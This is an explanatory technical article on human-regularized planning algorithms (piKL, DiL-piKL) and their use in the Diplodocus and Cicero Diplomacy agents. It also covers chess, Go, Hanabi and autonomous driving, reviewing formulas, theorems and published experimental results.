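4. For each player, it works out what every candidate would have scored against the orders just drawn for the others. To do so it applies the orders and lets a value network estimate the score from the resulting position.
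5. It updates each candidate's average score and goes back to step 2.

After 512 rounds the program averages each player's policies over all the rounds, and the agent draws its actual orders from its own average. In the notation of *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, the policy in round $t$ is

$$\pi_i^{t}(a) \;\propto\; \exp\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a) + \lambda_i \ln \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda_i}\right)$$

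where $Q_i^{t-1}(a)$ is the average score of action $a$ so far. The number $\kappa$ keeps the early policies from reacting too strongly to a few lucky draws, and it shrinks as the rounds go on. Once it is close to zero, the formula reduces to $\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, the solution for fixed opponents. With λ = 0 it is ordinary Hedge.

This procedure uses human data in three places. The imitation policy proposes the candidates and also serves as the anchor, and the value network was trained on human games. Jacob and colleagues then retrained that network to predict its own estimate after four to eight more phases of human-like play, because the raw estimates were less accurate. The anchor applies to all seven players, so the agent can use a single calculation to predict the other six players' orders and choose its own.

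The driving-side game shows how piKL can beat plain imitation. If British drivers keep left 95% of the time, two programs that imitated them would crash in 9.5% of their meetings and average 0.43 points. With piKL at λ = 1, the anchor makes keeping left more likely, which raises its expected score and makes it more likely still. Both drivers end up keeping left almost every time and average almost 1 point.

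At λ = 0.1, everyone keeping right is an equilibrium again, because a crash is far worse than the penalty for an unusual habit. The anchor still makes the planner favor the left in the first rounds, but unlucky early draws could lead the algorithm to settle on the right, which a strong anchor would prevent.

### What the theorems prove

The proofs use a quantity called *regret*. A player's regret after $T$ rounds, $R_i^T$, is how much more the best single policy would have earned over those rounds than the algorithm's policies did, with the penalties included. Jacob and colleagues prove that, if the learning rate is small enough, regret grows only in proportion to the logarithm of $T$, whatever the other players do, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. The later Diplodocus paper removed the condition on the learning rate and gave a bound that remains useful when λ is tiny.

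The first theorem limits how far the average policy $\bar\pi_i^T$ can stray from the anchor:

$$\lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi_i^T \,\|\, \tau_i) \;\le\; D_i + \frac{R_i^T}{T}$$

The player's reward is at most $D_i$. After many rounds the regret term vanishes and the divergence is at most $D_i/\lambda_i$, so doubling λ halves the bound. The theorem holds for any number of players, but the bound is loose at the settings used in practice. Diplomacy scores lie between 0 and 1, so $D_i$ is 1, and at λ = 0.1 the bound is 10. In the example, a France that always broke its promise would have a divergence of only ln 20, or about 3.

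The second theorem shows that in two-player zero-sum games, the average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game, in which neither player could gain more than the larger of the two values $\lambda_i\beta_i$ by switching to another policy. Here $\beta_i$ is $\ln(1/\tau_i(a))$ for the action $a$ that the anchor makes least likely. In Calhamer's puzzle, suppose people guard Naples 70% of the time and Tunis 30%, and attack each port half the time. The larger $\beta$ is then ln(1/0.3), about 1.2, so at λ = 0.1 neither side could gain more than 0.12 of a center by changing its policy. Players lose little by staying near human play in this example, but the guarantee weakens if people almost never take some action, because $\beta$ then becomes large.

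Seven-player Diplomacy has no such guarantee. Low regret still means that no player would have done much better by committing to one policy in advance, but the policies can still produce bad results once the program averages them. For example, two drivers who both keep left in half the rounds and both keep right in the other half never crash, and neither has any regret. But each driver's average policy is to pick a side at random, and if both followed their average policies independently, they would crash half the time.

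The theorems take $\tau$ as given and would hold even if it did not model human play, so only experiments can show whether piKL predicts human moves or plays well with humans.

### The link to quantal response equilibrium

Economists used a similar formula to describe imperfect players long before piKL. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, people make mistakes, but they make worse mistakes less often. The probability of an action falls exponentially with how much worse it is than the best one, given that everyone else errs in the same way.

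piKL produces this equilibrium if the anchor treats all actions as equally likely. The term $\tau(a)$ then cancels out and leaves probabilities proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$. In the promise example at λ = 0.1, a France with such an anchor would break its word 62% of the time, compared with 8% for the France with the human anchor. The older model knows that people are imprecise, but it doesn't know that they tend to keep promises. piKL adds that information from the records of human games.

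Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) later presented a related algorithm in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*. It finds quantal response equilibria in games with many moves, and its error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. It is also for two-player zero-sum games, so it does not cover Diplomacy.

### Chess and Go

In chess and Go the players move in turn and see everything, so Jacob and colleagues could use a standard method, Monte Carlo tree search. The program simulates many lines of play from the current position. At each position $s$ along a line it picks the move with the highest value of

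$$Q(s,a) + c\,\tau(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of move $a$ so far and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it. The second term sends the search first to moves that $\tau$ considers likely and fades as the search tries them more often. The program then chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each one.

Programs such as AlphaZero use this rule with a $\tau$ learned from self-play. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) showed that this hand-crafted rule approximately maximizes expected score minus a KL penalty. Ordinary tree search with a $\tau$ learned from human games is therefore already close to piKL.

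Tree search differs from piKL in two ways. First, it penalizes the reversed divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$, which becomes infinite if the planner gives zero probability to a move that people play. In the promise example at λ = 0.003, the reversed penalty would leave France a 6% chance of keeping its word, while piKL leaves practically none. Jacob and colleagues report that the direction of the divergence made little difference in their experiments. Second, the implied λ is roughly $c/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ simulations, so with a fixed $c$, running a hundred times as many simulations makes the penalty ten times weaker.

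The researchers used 50 simulations per move. For chess, they used three existing Maia models, each trained on about 10 million Lichess games from one rating group. For Go, they trained their own model on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each model's first choice matched the human's move, and how often the model with search beat the same model without it. The values of λ are approximate, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

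| $c$ | λ | Maia1100 | Maia1500 | Maia1900 | Go | Wins in chess (Maia1900) | Wins in Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% | 57.8% | – | – |
| 10 | 1.4 | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% | 58.1% | 72% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.7 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 58.3% | 80% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 58.5% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% | 58.1% | 92% | 95% |
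| 0.5 | 0.07 | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% | 57.1% | 94% | 96% |

Over much of this range, search made the models both stronger and better at predicting human moves. Maia1900's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and the Go model's from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small but much larger than the standard error of about 0.1 points, and neighbouring settings improved accuracy too, so the gains don't come from picking one lucky setting. Earlier researchers had reported that search made human chess moves harder to predict, but they used a standard engine's settings, which correspond to a weaker anchor.

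Search also improved the predicted probabilities of the other moves. To measure this, Jacob and colleagues calculated the smooth solution that the search approximates, because with 50 simulations the program sometimes never tries the move that the person played. It then gives that move a probability of zero, which makes the standard error measure infinite. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which used piKL as a stand-in for a human partner when training an AI assistant, did the same for the same reason.

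### Why planning helps to predict strong players

An imitation network predicts a player's move without searching ahead. If a chess capture looks natural but loses the queen three moves later, the network gives it a high probability because many people would play it. A strong player usually sees the trap, and a predictor that searches ahead will also detect it.

The results fit this explanation. The best setting improved accuracy by 0.2 points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 points around 1500 and 1.1 points around 1900. Search also helped more in slower games, when people have more time to think. The gain for Maia1900 was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 1.7 points in ten-minute games. Search helped even more when Jacob and colleagues used a model to predict players stronger than those it had learned from.

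Another possibility is that search mostly makes up for weaknesses in the imitation model. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, a better imitator that considers all the previous moves in the game as well as the current position. Without search, Allie predicted 55.7% of human moves, against 51.6% for the Maia models on the same test. That 4.1-point difference is several times what search added to Maia1900 (in a test with different players), so better imitation alone can supply much of what the Maia models missed. Zhang and colleagues used search to match people's strength, and their program searched longer in positions where it predicted a person would think longer. In 7,483 games against people on Lichess, this version came within 49 rating points of its opponents' level on average.

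Even a good imitation model seems to need search to predict the strongest players well. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, took a newer Maia model and had the chess engine Stockfish evaluate its 16 most likely moves. A small network then learned how much to adjust their probabilities. Prediction error fell by about 4% for players rated 2800 to 2900, 12% for those rated 2900 to 3000 and 22% above 3000. In blitz games above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Training the same network without Stockfish's evaluations showed that the gains came from the evaluations, not the extra training data.

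The top group has only 105 players, and cheating could inflate the result. Carlson removed accounts that Lichess had labelled as bots or flagged for breaking its rules, which made up most of the raw data above 3000, but any undetected engine users would be easier to predict with an engine. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot found long ago that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players and mainly see better moves at once. If that is right, the search may partly be reproducing knowledge that masters have and the network lacks. The larger gains in slow games suggest that calculation also plays some part.

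A strong player is easier to predict if the model includes their goals. piKL's formula represents a person's habits with $\tau$ and their desire to win with $Q$.

### No-press Diplomacy

In 226 Diplomacy games held out of training, Jacob and colleagues measured how often a planner's most likely order for a unit matched the human player's order. They also had one copy of each planner play against six copies of the imitation policy, and one copy of the imitation policy play against six copies of each planner. The unanchored planners in the last two rows used the same candidate moves and value network as piKL.

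| Planner | Its score among six imitators | A lone imitator's score among six of it |
|---|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| piKL, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| piKL, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| piKL, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Hedge, no anchor | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching, no anchor | 46.2% | 1.4% |

At λ = 0.1, piKL predicted the moves of both beginners and strong players as accurately as the imitation policy did, and the researchers reported that it scored 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, its score was about 5% higher and its accuracy about 6% higher than those of the planners without an anchor. Agents trained by self-play were far less accurate, with DORA matching 29.1% of human orders. The agent that began from human play and then trained without an anchor matched 37.8%, so starting from human play did not keep it close to how people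 play.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a penalty like this could only hurt a planner facing a perfect opponent. Here a mild penalty raised the score, probably because it applies to all seven players. A planner without the penalty predicts that the others will find the best replies, while piKL predicts that they will play somewhat like people, as they did in this test.

The test favored piKL because its six opponents followed the same policy it used as its anchor. The researchers therefore also filled each seat at random from a pool of eight agents, some human-like and some not. piKL at λ = 0.001 came first with 32.9%, but regret matching was close behind with 31.3%, and each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points. The anchor clearly made piKL's play more human-like without lowering its score. There is less evidence that it made the agent stronger, and no people played in any of these games.

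The best-scoring setting, λ = 0.001, lets the agent depart from human play for very small gains. In the promise example, France would be as likely to break its word as to keep it if breaking it gained 0.003, or 0.3% of the total score. The agent therefore plays like people mainly when it has little to gain from playing differently.

In Diplomacy, unlike in chess and Go, piKL never clearly predicted people better than the imitation policy did. Jacob and colleagues note this without explaining it, but their set-up suggests some reasons. At λ = 0.1, an order that improves the expected score by 0.02 becomes only 22% more likely relative to the alternatives, which will seldom change the planner's first choice, so it is not very surprising that piKL matched the imitation policy's accuracy at that setting. At lower settings the planner relies more on its estimates of the score, which are probably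 much rougher than in chess. The program searches only one turn ahead, and its value network was trained on a limited number of games whose results depended on seven people. A poor set of orders in Diplomacy may also do a player very little harm if the neighbours are friendly, whereas a chess blunder can turn a win into a loss within a few moves.

People may also have reasons for their orders that a score-maximizing planner doesn't account for. A player who attacks a former ally out of revenge gains nothing by it, but the imitation policy can learn from game records that players do this. The planners' predictions were still more accurate for higher-rated players than for lower-rated ones, so calculation may matter in Diplomacy as it does in chess.

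The Hanabi results were similar. The planner assumed that its partner would follow the imitation policy, so it used the fixed-opponent formula directly. The imitator predicted 63.6% of human moves, and piKL at λ = 10 or 20 predicted at most slightly more, within the margin of error. Search without an anchor predicted only 25.3%. Two piKL players at λ = 10 averaged 15.2 points together, compared with 8.8 for two imitators, but much of the imitators' weakness came from choosing moves at random in proportion to their probabilities. When imitators always chose the most likely move, they averaged 19.7 points without planning, and piKL players that did the same averaged 22.0.

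In Diplomacy, the best setting for predicting people was different from the best setting for playing against them. At λ = 0.1 the planner predicted people as well as the imitator did, but it scored less than half as much as it did at λ = 0.001. In the version of piKL that Jacob and colleagues tested, all seven players share a single λ, so a designer has to choose between accurate prediction and strong play. Diplodocus instead uses a range of values to predict people and a low one to choose its own moves.

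## Predicting people at one setting and acting at another: the Diplodocus experiments

Diplodocus's planner, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), lets it use different λ values for predicting and for acting. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Meta's researchers combined this planner with self-play to train two versions of the agent, then tested both in games with people.

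### A mixture of player types

DiL-piKL changes one step of piKL. In each round of simulation, the program draws a λ for each player from a fixed list and uses it in the piKL formula to compute that player's policy. Over a few hundred rounds, the program therefore plans against a mix of player types, some close to human habits and some more calculating, without information about which type each player is.

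Suppose again that people in France's position keep a promise to England 95% of the time, but that breaking it would now gain France only 0.005, or half a percent of the total score. Diplodocus's list has four values, all equally likely. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the formula gives these results:

| λ | Chance that France breaks its promise |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.01 | 8% |
| 0.001 | 89% |
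| 0.0001 | Almost 100% |

The average is about 50%, so the agent would expect another player playing France to break the promise about half the time. If the agent were playing France, it would use only the last row and break the promise almost every time.

The 50% is also far above the 5% in the human records, because two of the four types mostly follow the expected score. The mixture therefore represents people who calculate to different degrees, and can overestimate how readily they break a promise for a small gain.

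The mixture also gives mistakes a higher probability. Suppose people choose equally often between two orders, one of which has an expected score 0.1 lower than the other. With a single λ of 0.01, piKL gives the worse order a probability of less than one in 20,000. The mixture gives it about 7%, because a quarter of the simulated players have a λ of 0.1 and still choose it fairly often.

The researchers prove that piKL's regret guarantee holds for every type. They also prove that in two-player zero-sum games the policies themselves converge to the penalized game's only equilibrium, whereas the earlier guarantee covered only the policies' averages. This convergence proof does not cover seven-player Diplomacy.

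### Two settings

During a game, Diplodocus predicts the other players with the four values from 0.0001 to 0.1 and chooses its own orders at 0.0001. On the first turn, it instead predicts with values from 0.01 to about 0.3 and acts at 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

At 0.0001, the anchor has very little influence on the agent's actions. A gain of 0.0003, or 0.03% of the total score, makes the agent as likely to break the promise as to keep it. After the first turn, the anchor mainly decides between orders that the agent rates as almost equally good. Modelling people and resembling them are thus separate settings, which matters for whether human norms entered Cicero's goals.

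The simulated opponents respond to Diplodocus as if it, too, could be any of the four types, although it always acts as the most calculating one. The researchers explain that real players don't know the agent's type either. In effect, the agent assumes when planning that others will expect it to play somewhat more like a human than it does.

### Self-play with a fixed anchor

The training method, RL-DiL-piKL, uses DORA's training loop but starts from a model trained on human play, keeps the anchor policy fixed and plans with DiL-piKL. The researchers trained the anchor on about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, using only moves by the higher-rated half of players, so it represents people who are better than average.

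In self-play, the program picks each move with a λ drawn at random from the list, and the proposal network learns to predict the policy of a randomly drawn type. The network therefore keeps proposing ordinary human moves as well as highly calculated ones. The value network trains on positions that arise from both, and learns their value when play continues between human-like players who blunder less than pure imitators. This matters for stalemate lines, chains of units that no attacker can break if the defender gives exactly the right orders. A value network trained on play with frequent blunders would undervalue these lines.

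The two versions of Diplodocus differ only in the λ values used in training. Diplodocus-Low was trained with 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High with 0.01 and 0.1. In actual games, both use the settings described above.

DiL-piKL helped a great deal only on networks that had gone through the new training. On networks trained by imitation alone, it scored little better than a planner with no anchor.

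### BRBot and the tests against other programs

The ideal control for measuring how much the pull toward human play contributes would be an agent that models people in the same way but has no such pull on its own actions. BRBot is the closest to this. In each of its training games, one player maximized its expected score (λ = 0) while the other six followed the human-imitation policy almost exactly (λ close to infinity), so BRBot learned an approximate best response to a model of humans.

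The control is imperfect because BRBot's model of people is also cruder. BRBot trained against pure imitators, while Diplodocus trained against players that also plan. The paper doesn't state which λ values BRBot's planner used during the test games, and its table of training settings swaps BRBot's two values.

The researchers first tested each agent in 1,000 games with a pool of eight other programs, filling all seven seats at random. The standard error of each score is one percentage point.

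| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | 28% |
| Human-started self-play, fixed move proposals | 20% |
| BRBot | 18% |
| Human-started self-play, updated move proposals | 15% |
| HedgeBot (human-trained networks, planner without an anchor) | 14% |
| DORA | 13% |

Diplodocus beat BRBot by about 10 points, far more than chance would explain. But five of the eight programs in the pool used DiL-piKL, so they resembled Diplodocus's model of its opponents. The pool contained no pure imitators, the kind of opponent BRBot had trained against.

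The researchers also tracked several agents through training, measuring each agent's score against six HedgeBots and how often its policy network's most likely order matched the human's order in about 630 games held out from training. DORA and the human-started agent without an anchor drifted away from human play during training. Diplodocus-High greatly improved its score while still matching human orders at a high rate, so the fixed anchor prevented the drift, which starting from human play alone had not done.

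This is the accuracy of the policy network, which learns to predict a mixture of types. It shows that Diplodocus-High kept a good model of people during self-play, but not how closely the orders the agent played, at a λ of 0.0001, resembled human ones.

### The tournament with people

For the main test, the researchers recruited 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts, from Diplomacy mailing lists and webDiplomacy. They played 200 games without messages, each with six people and one agent. Each of four agents played 50 games. Players had five minutes per turn.

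All the players were anonymous. They knew that every game included an AI agent but not which player it was. If they had known, the six humans might have ganged up on it, because the only machine would have been an easy target to agree on. The researchers paid people by the hour instead of by results to discourage collusion. Players therefore had no financial reason to try hard, although many presumably wanted to win anyway.

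Games were supposed to end at random, with a 20% chance at the start of each game year from 1909 to 1912 and a 40% chance from 1913 on. The players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them. But the contractor who ran the tournament ended too many of roughly the first 80 games between 1909 and 1911. The researchers corrected this once they noticed it. Shorter games leave less time for revenge, so the error could have helped agents that betray their allies, but the paper doesn't report separate scores for the affected games.

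The table shows the four agents and the two highest-ranked people. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and artificial, who played at least five games. It uses Elo ratings, which account for the strength of a player's opponents and which country the player controlled.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
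| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| Second-ranked human | 4 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than anyone who played more than two games. But the margins of error (one standard error) are too large to conclude that Diplodocus was better than the best people. The researchers claim only that it played at least as well as the experts in this group.

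DORA trained without any human games, but its 13% was close to an equal share of 14.3%, so it was roughly an average player. Its low rank shows that it was well below the strong players, although it had beaten the best humans in the two-player version of the game.

BRBot scored 10 points more than DORA, about twice the standard error of the difference. This suggests that a model of people helps a lot even if the agent's own actions aren't regularized toward human play. Diplodocus-High scored 4 points more than BRBot, but the standard error of that difference was nearly 6 points. The researchers acknowledge that the tournament alone does not clearly separate the two, but note that the same order appeared in the tests against other programs.

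Even if Diplodocus is better than BRBot, its resemblance to people may not be the reason. After the first turn, the anchor had almost no effect on Diplodocus's own actions. Diplodocus's advantage probably comes at least partly from a better model of the other players and from a value network trained on more realistic games. In training, though, the anchor kept Diplodocus-High's own play close to human play, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. A better control would have been an agent with Diplodocus's model of others and a λ of exactly zero for itself, in both training and play.

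### What three experts thought

Scores don't measure how an agent treats its neighbours, so the researchers asked three Diplomacy experts to review the agents' games. Each expert received seven games from each agent, one per country, with labels that hid which agent had played. No two experts reviewed the same games.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. The first and third preferred Diplodocus-Low. The first called its play exceptional, and the third said it signalled alliances in very human ways. The second thought Diplodocus-Low was very weak, saying it abandoned its own position for "questionable adventures" that usually failed. The experts may have different standards, but they also saw different games, and seven games is a small sample when so much depends on a player's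 neighbours.

The experts also disagreed about Diplodocus-High. The second expert admired its discipline in leaving weak allies alone when it could easily have taken their centers. The first expert would least like to work with it, because it seemed to be "very much in it for itself". The third thought it cooperated well but kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined.

BRBot's signals puzzled all three experts. The first saw it constantly offering support to everyone. Neighbours learn nothing from this, and it can look "a little duplicitous". Since BRBot still attacked whenever it had the chance, he judged the signalling superficial and unlikely to work more than once. The second saw random support orders with no plan behind them. The third noticed that BRBot sometimes supported other players in ways that suggested they could take BRBot's own centers.

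A likely explanation is that BRBot learned to exploit its training partners. If an imitation policy tends to respond to a support order with friendlier moves, sending such orders to everyone improves BRBot's results in training. Human players notice that the sender is also supporting their enemies. BRBot's 23% shows that this weakness did not ruin its results in anonymous games, where players could not recognise it from an earlier game.

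DORA's main fault was instead that it did not account for vindictiveness, according to the first expert. People may prefer punishing an attacker to making their best move. In one game as Turkey, DORA repeatedly left itself open to Russia, apparently expecting no attack. The third expert similarly found that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. DORA made this mistake because it trained only with copies of itself, which followed an equilibrium and never took revenge when doing so would hurt their own position.

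This is the experiment's clearest sign that prescriptive norms matter to a no-press agent. People punish behaviour they resent, and an agent that cannot predict this loses centers. Diplodocus could have learned about this retaliation from its human data, but the experts did not say whether it handled vindictive players better.

### Human-regularized agents in Hanabi

Later Diplomacy researchers reused the planner. *DipLLM*, for example, used piKL to estimate how much each order was worth, and used those estimates to train a language model to choose orders. Tests in other games are better evidence of whether the method works in general.

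*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* similarly used different settings for predicting and acting in Hanabi. The researchers modelled partners of different skill with λ values around 1, 2, 5 and 10, and trained their own agent, with a λ of 0.1, to respond to them. During games, the agent also searched ahead to avoid serious mistakes. The researchers compared this agent with an unregularized best response to a human-imitation model, the Hanabi counterpart to BRBot.

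In the first experiment, 56 people of mixed ability played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, all anonymous. They averaged 17.2 points with the regularized agent, 16.7 with the plain best response and 14.5 with the expert. The two agents' scores were too close to tell apart. In the second experiment, experts played over 100 games with each agent and averaged 22.2 points with the regularized one and 21.2 with the other, a difference that was again not quite significant (p = 0.097). As in Diplomacy, an agent that responded to a model of people did well, and the full method added a small, uncertain benefit.

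These researchers had about 240,000 human games. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that had far fewer, with at most 1,858 two-player games to learn from. It scored each method by pairing it with artificial partners that stood in for people. These partners had been built by human-regularized self-play from over 100,000 games.

| Agent | Average score with the stand-ins | Error in predicting human moves |
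|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a human-imitation model | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Human-regularized self-play | 12.8 | 0.96 |
| Imitation alone | 2.1 | 0.86 |

In the two-player game, human-regularized self-play did much worse than off-belief learning, which uses no human games. The imitation policy predicted human moves best but was the worst partner of the four agents, while the best response was a good partner despite predicting poorly. With three players, human-regularized self-play scored 14.0, better than the best response's 11.9, but the researchers had no off-belief agent to compare it with.

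With plenty of data, two-player stand-ins trained with this method scored 3 to 4 points higher when playing with copies of themselves than those trained by imitation alone. The share of games in which they lost everything fell from between 11% and 18% to about 0.1%, but they predicted human moves slightly less accurately. No people took part in these tests, so an agent that works well with the stand-ins might work less well with real players.

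An anchor trained on little data can also miss rare human habits. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) trained an imitation model on 1,700 human Hanabi games. The model learned the common conventions. It also played cards it had received no hints about, but not in the situations where people do. Each of those situations accounted for only about 1% of plays in the training data, and whether the model lost a habit depended on how rare it was, not on how distinctively human it was. The same could happen in Diplomacy with a rare but damaging reaction such as revenge, though nobody has tested this.

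### Human-regularized driving

Driving is a natural application because a car has to fit in with people whose conventions it cannot negotiate. In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) rewarded simulated drivers only for reaching their destination, and slightly penalized them for departing from a policy trained to imitate just 30 minutes of recorded human driving.

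The researchers then placed one of these drivers among recorded human traffic in 10,000 new scenes. It collided in 14.7% of them, compared with 27.3% for a driver trained by self-play without the penalty. The rates were 6.4% and 8.9% when each drove among copies of itself, so the improvement was larger with unfamiliar partners. The imitation policy also collided in about 14% of scenes with recorded traffic, but it reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the regularized driver.

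Two years later, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues repeated the idea in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), using about 60 years of simulated driving. With a 30-minute anchor, the car caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes with recorded traffic, compared with 2.1% without the anchor and 1.6% for a leading imitation model trained on 52 days of human driving. The anchored car kept a greater distance, gave way at intersections and took longer to arrive. It also left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6%, so it completed about the same share of trips without an accident as the car without the anchor.

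More human data brought little further improvement. In Hanabi, by contrast, 1,858 games were not enough, perhaps because Hanabi involves more conventions. A short recording of driving can show which side of the road people use and how much space they leave, but a short record of Hanabi games can't cover all the meanings that players give to hints. *SPACeR* (2025) instead used a large model of human driving to reward human-like behaviour during self-play, and reported results competitive with the best imitation methods.

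Unlike Diplodocus, these cars have no separate low setting for their own actions. The penalty directly shapes how they drive and teaches them habits the reward doesn't cover, such as keeping a safe distance. Driving like people should also help other drivers predict what the car will do. The tests with recorded traffic can't measure this benefit, because recorded drivers follow the same path whatever the car does. Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their cars with rule-based drivers that adjust to the vehicle ahead, but they don't establish how well the results would apply to real roads.

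## How Cicero joins a language model to a planner

Diplodocus predicts its neighbours' next orders from the board and their past orders. In the full game players also negotiate, so Cicero has to work out what a message implies about the sender's next orders and write messages that fit its own plans. A planner similar to the one in Diplodocus chooses the orders, and a language model writes English messages based on that plan.

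### Three replies from England

In an example from *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. It proposes a truce so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. Cicero's plan then depends on England's reply.

If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for the French fleet going back to the North Atlantic, Cicero, playing France, predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw. It moves its fleet back as agreed and starts to move its armies away from the coast.

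If England answers that France has fought it all game and can't be trusted, Cicero estimates the chance of an English attack at about 90%. Cicero then sends its fleet against Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast.

England may also agree to leave the Channel but demand that France move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. This sounds as friendly as the first reply, but it would leave France open to attack. Cicero pulls back the fleet and keeps the armies where they are.

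### Predicting each player

Cicero's anchor policy is an imitation model that takes the board, the recent orders and Cicero's own conversations as input and predicts every player's orders. It learned from games in which people talked before they moved, so it reflects how often people do what they say they will. That frequency is a descriptive norm, and Cicero could hardly negotiate without estimating it.

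The anchor alone is easy to mislead. In one test position, with the agent as England, the model gave a 94% probability to England shipping an army to Norway. The researchers then added a message in which Russia thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave the move to Belgium 85%. In human games, people rarely write such messages without a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as evidence of one. Meta's *CICERO* (2022), the company's announcement of the project, warns that a rival could use the same trick to persuade an imitation agent to give up Paris.

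Planning with piKL corrects this because it lowers the probability of an order with a poor expected score, even if the conversation seems to call for that order. Cicero discounts a promise to the extent that the player who made it would benefit from breaking it, and it uses no separate lie detector during play.

Before planning, Cicero lists candidate sets of orders for each player. It samples 30 from the anchor. To include good moves that people might overlook, it also draws up to 1,024 samples from a policy that learned by self-play and ignores messages, and keeps the 30 most likely under that policy. It then narrows these 60 to the 35 most likely under the anchor, so a strong move that almost nobody would play can be dropped before planning starts.

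Diplodocus runs its planner for all seven players at once, as if everybody had the same information. This doesn't work when players talk in private. If Cicero is playing Italy and has told Austria that it will move to Venice, the planner shouldn't let France react to that plan. Cicero therefore runs DiL-piKL separately for itself and each of the other six players, using anchors based on the messages that pair has exchanged. In each of 256 rounds, it draws orders for the pair, then draws orders for the other five players from the self-play policy, which takes the pair's orders into account. A value network estimates the score from the resulting position.

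As in Diplodocus, the simulated players have different anchor strengths (λ). Cicero uses six equally likely values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. It raises them in positions where the estimated scores vary a lot, because people seemed to react less to a given difference in score in those positions. It also multiplies them by ten on the first turn, when Diplodocus raises them too.

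These values are higher than those in Diplodocus, so Cicero predicts that people will stick more closely to their habits. In the example where France would gain 0.005 by breaking its promise to England, Diplodocus would give about a 50% chance of a breach. Cicero's six values, before any rescaling, give about 22%.

### Agreements Cicero cannot see

Cicero now has a separate prediction for each player, but the other players have also been talking to one another. Germany may have agreed to support a French attack on either the Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero can't observe which. If it treats France and Germany as independent, it will predict many attacks in which Germany supports the wrong move, a mistake that allies who have talked seldom make.

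To correct for this, Cicero samples 1,000 combinations of orders from its separate predictions and gives each combination the weight

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a)}{\prod_j \pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a_j)}$$

Here $a$ is a combination of orders for the six other players, $a_j$ is player $j$'s part of it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the self-play policy. The numerator is the probability that the players give these orders together, and the denominator is what that probability would be if they chose independently.

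Suppose Cicero predicts that France attacks each of two regions half the time and that Germany supports each attack half the time. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 25%. If the self-play policy gives 45% to each combination in which Germany supports the attack France makes, and 5% to each of the other two, the weights are 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. After reweighting, France is still equally likely to attack either region, but the probability that Germany supports the attack rises from 50% to 90%.

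### Choosing the orders

Cicero then chooses its own orders by

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \big[\,u(a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a)\,\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.003$$

where $u(a)$ is its expected score (from 0 to 1) against the reweighted prediction and $\tau(a)$ is the probability that the anchor gives to the orders after the conversation so far.

Cicero plays the action that has the highest probability under the piKL formula for fixed opponents. It does not draw its orders at random, so its messages can refer to a definite plan.

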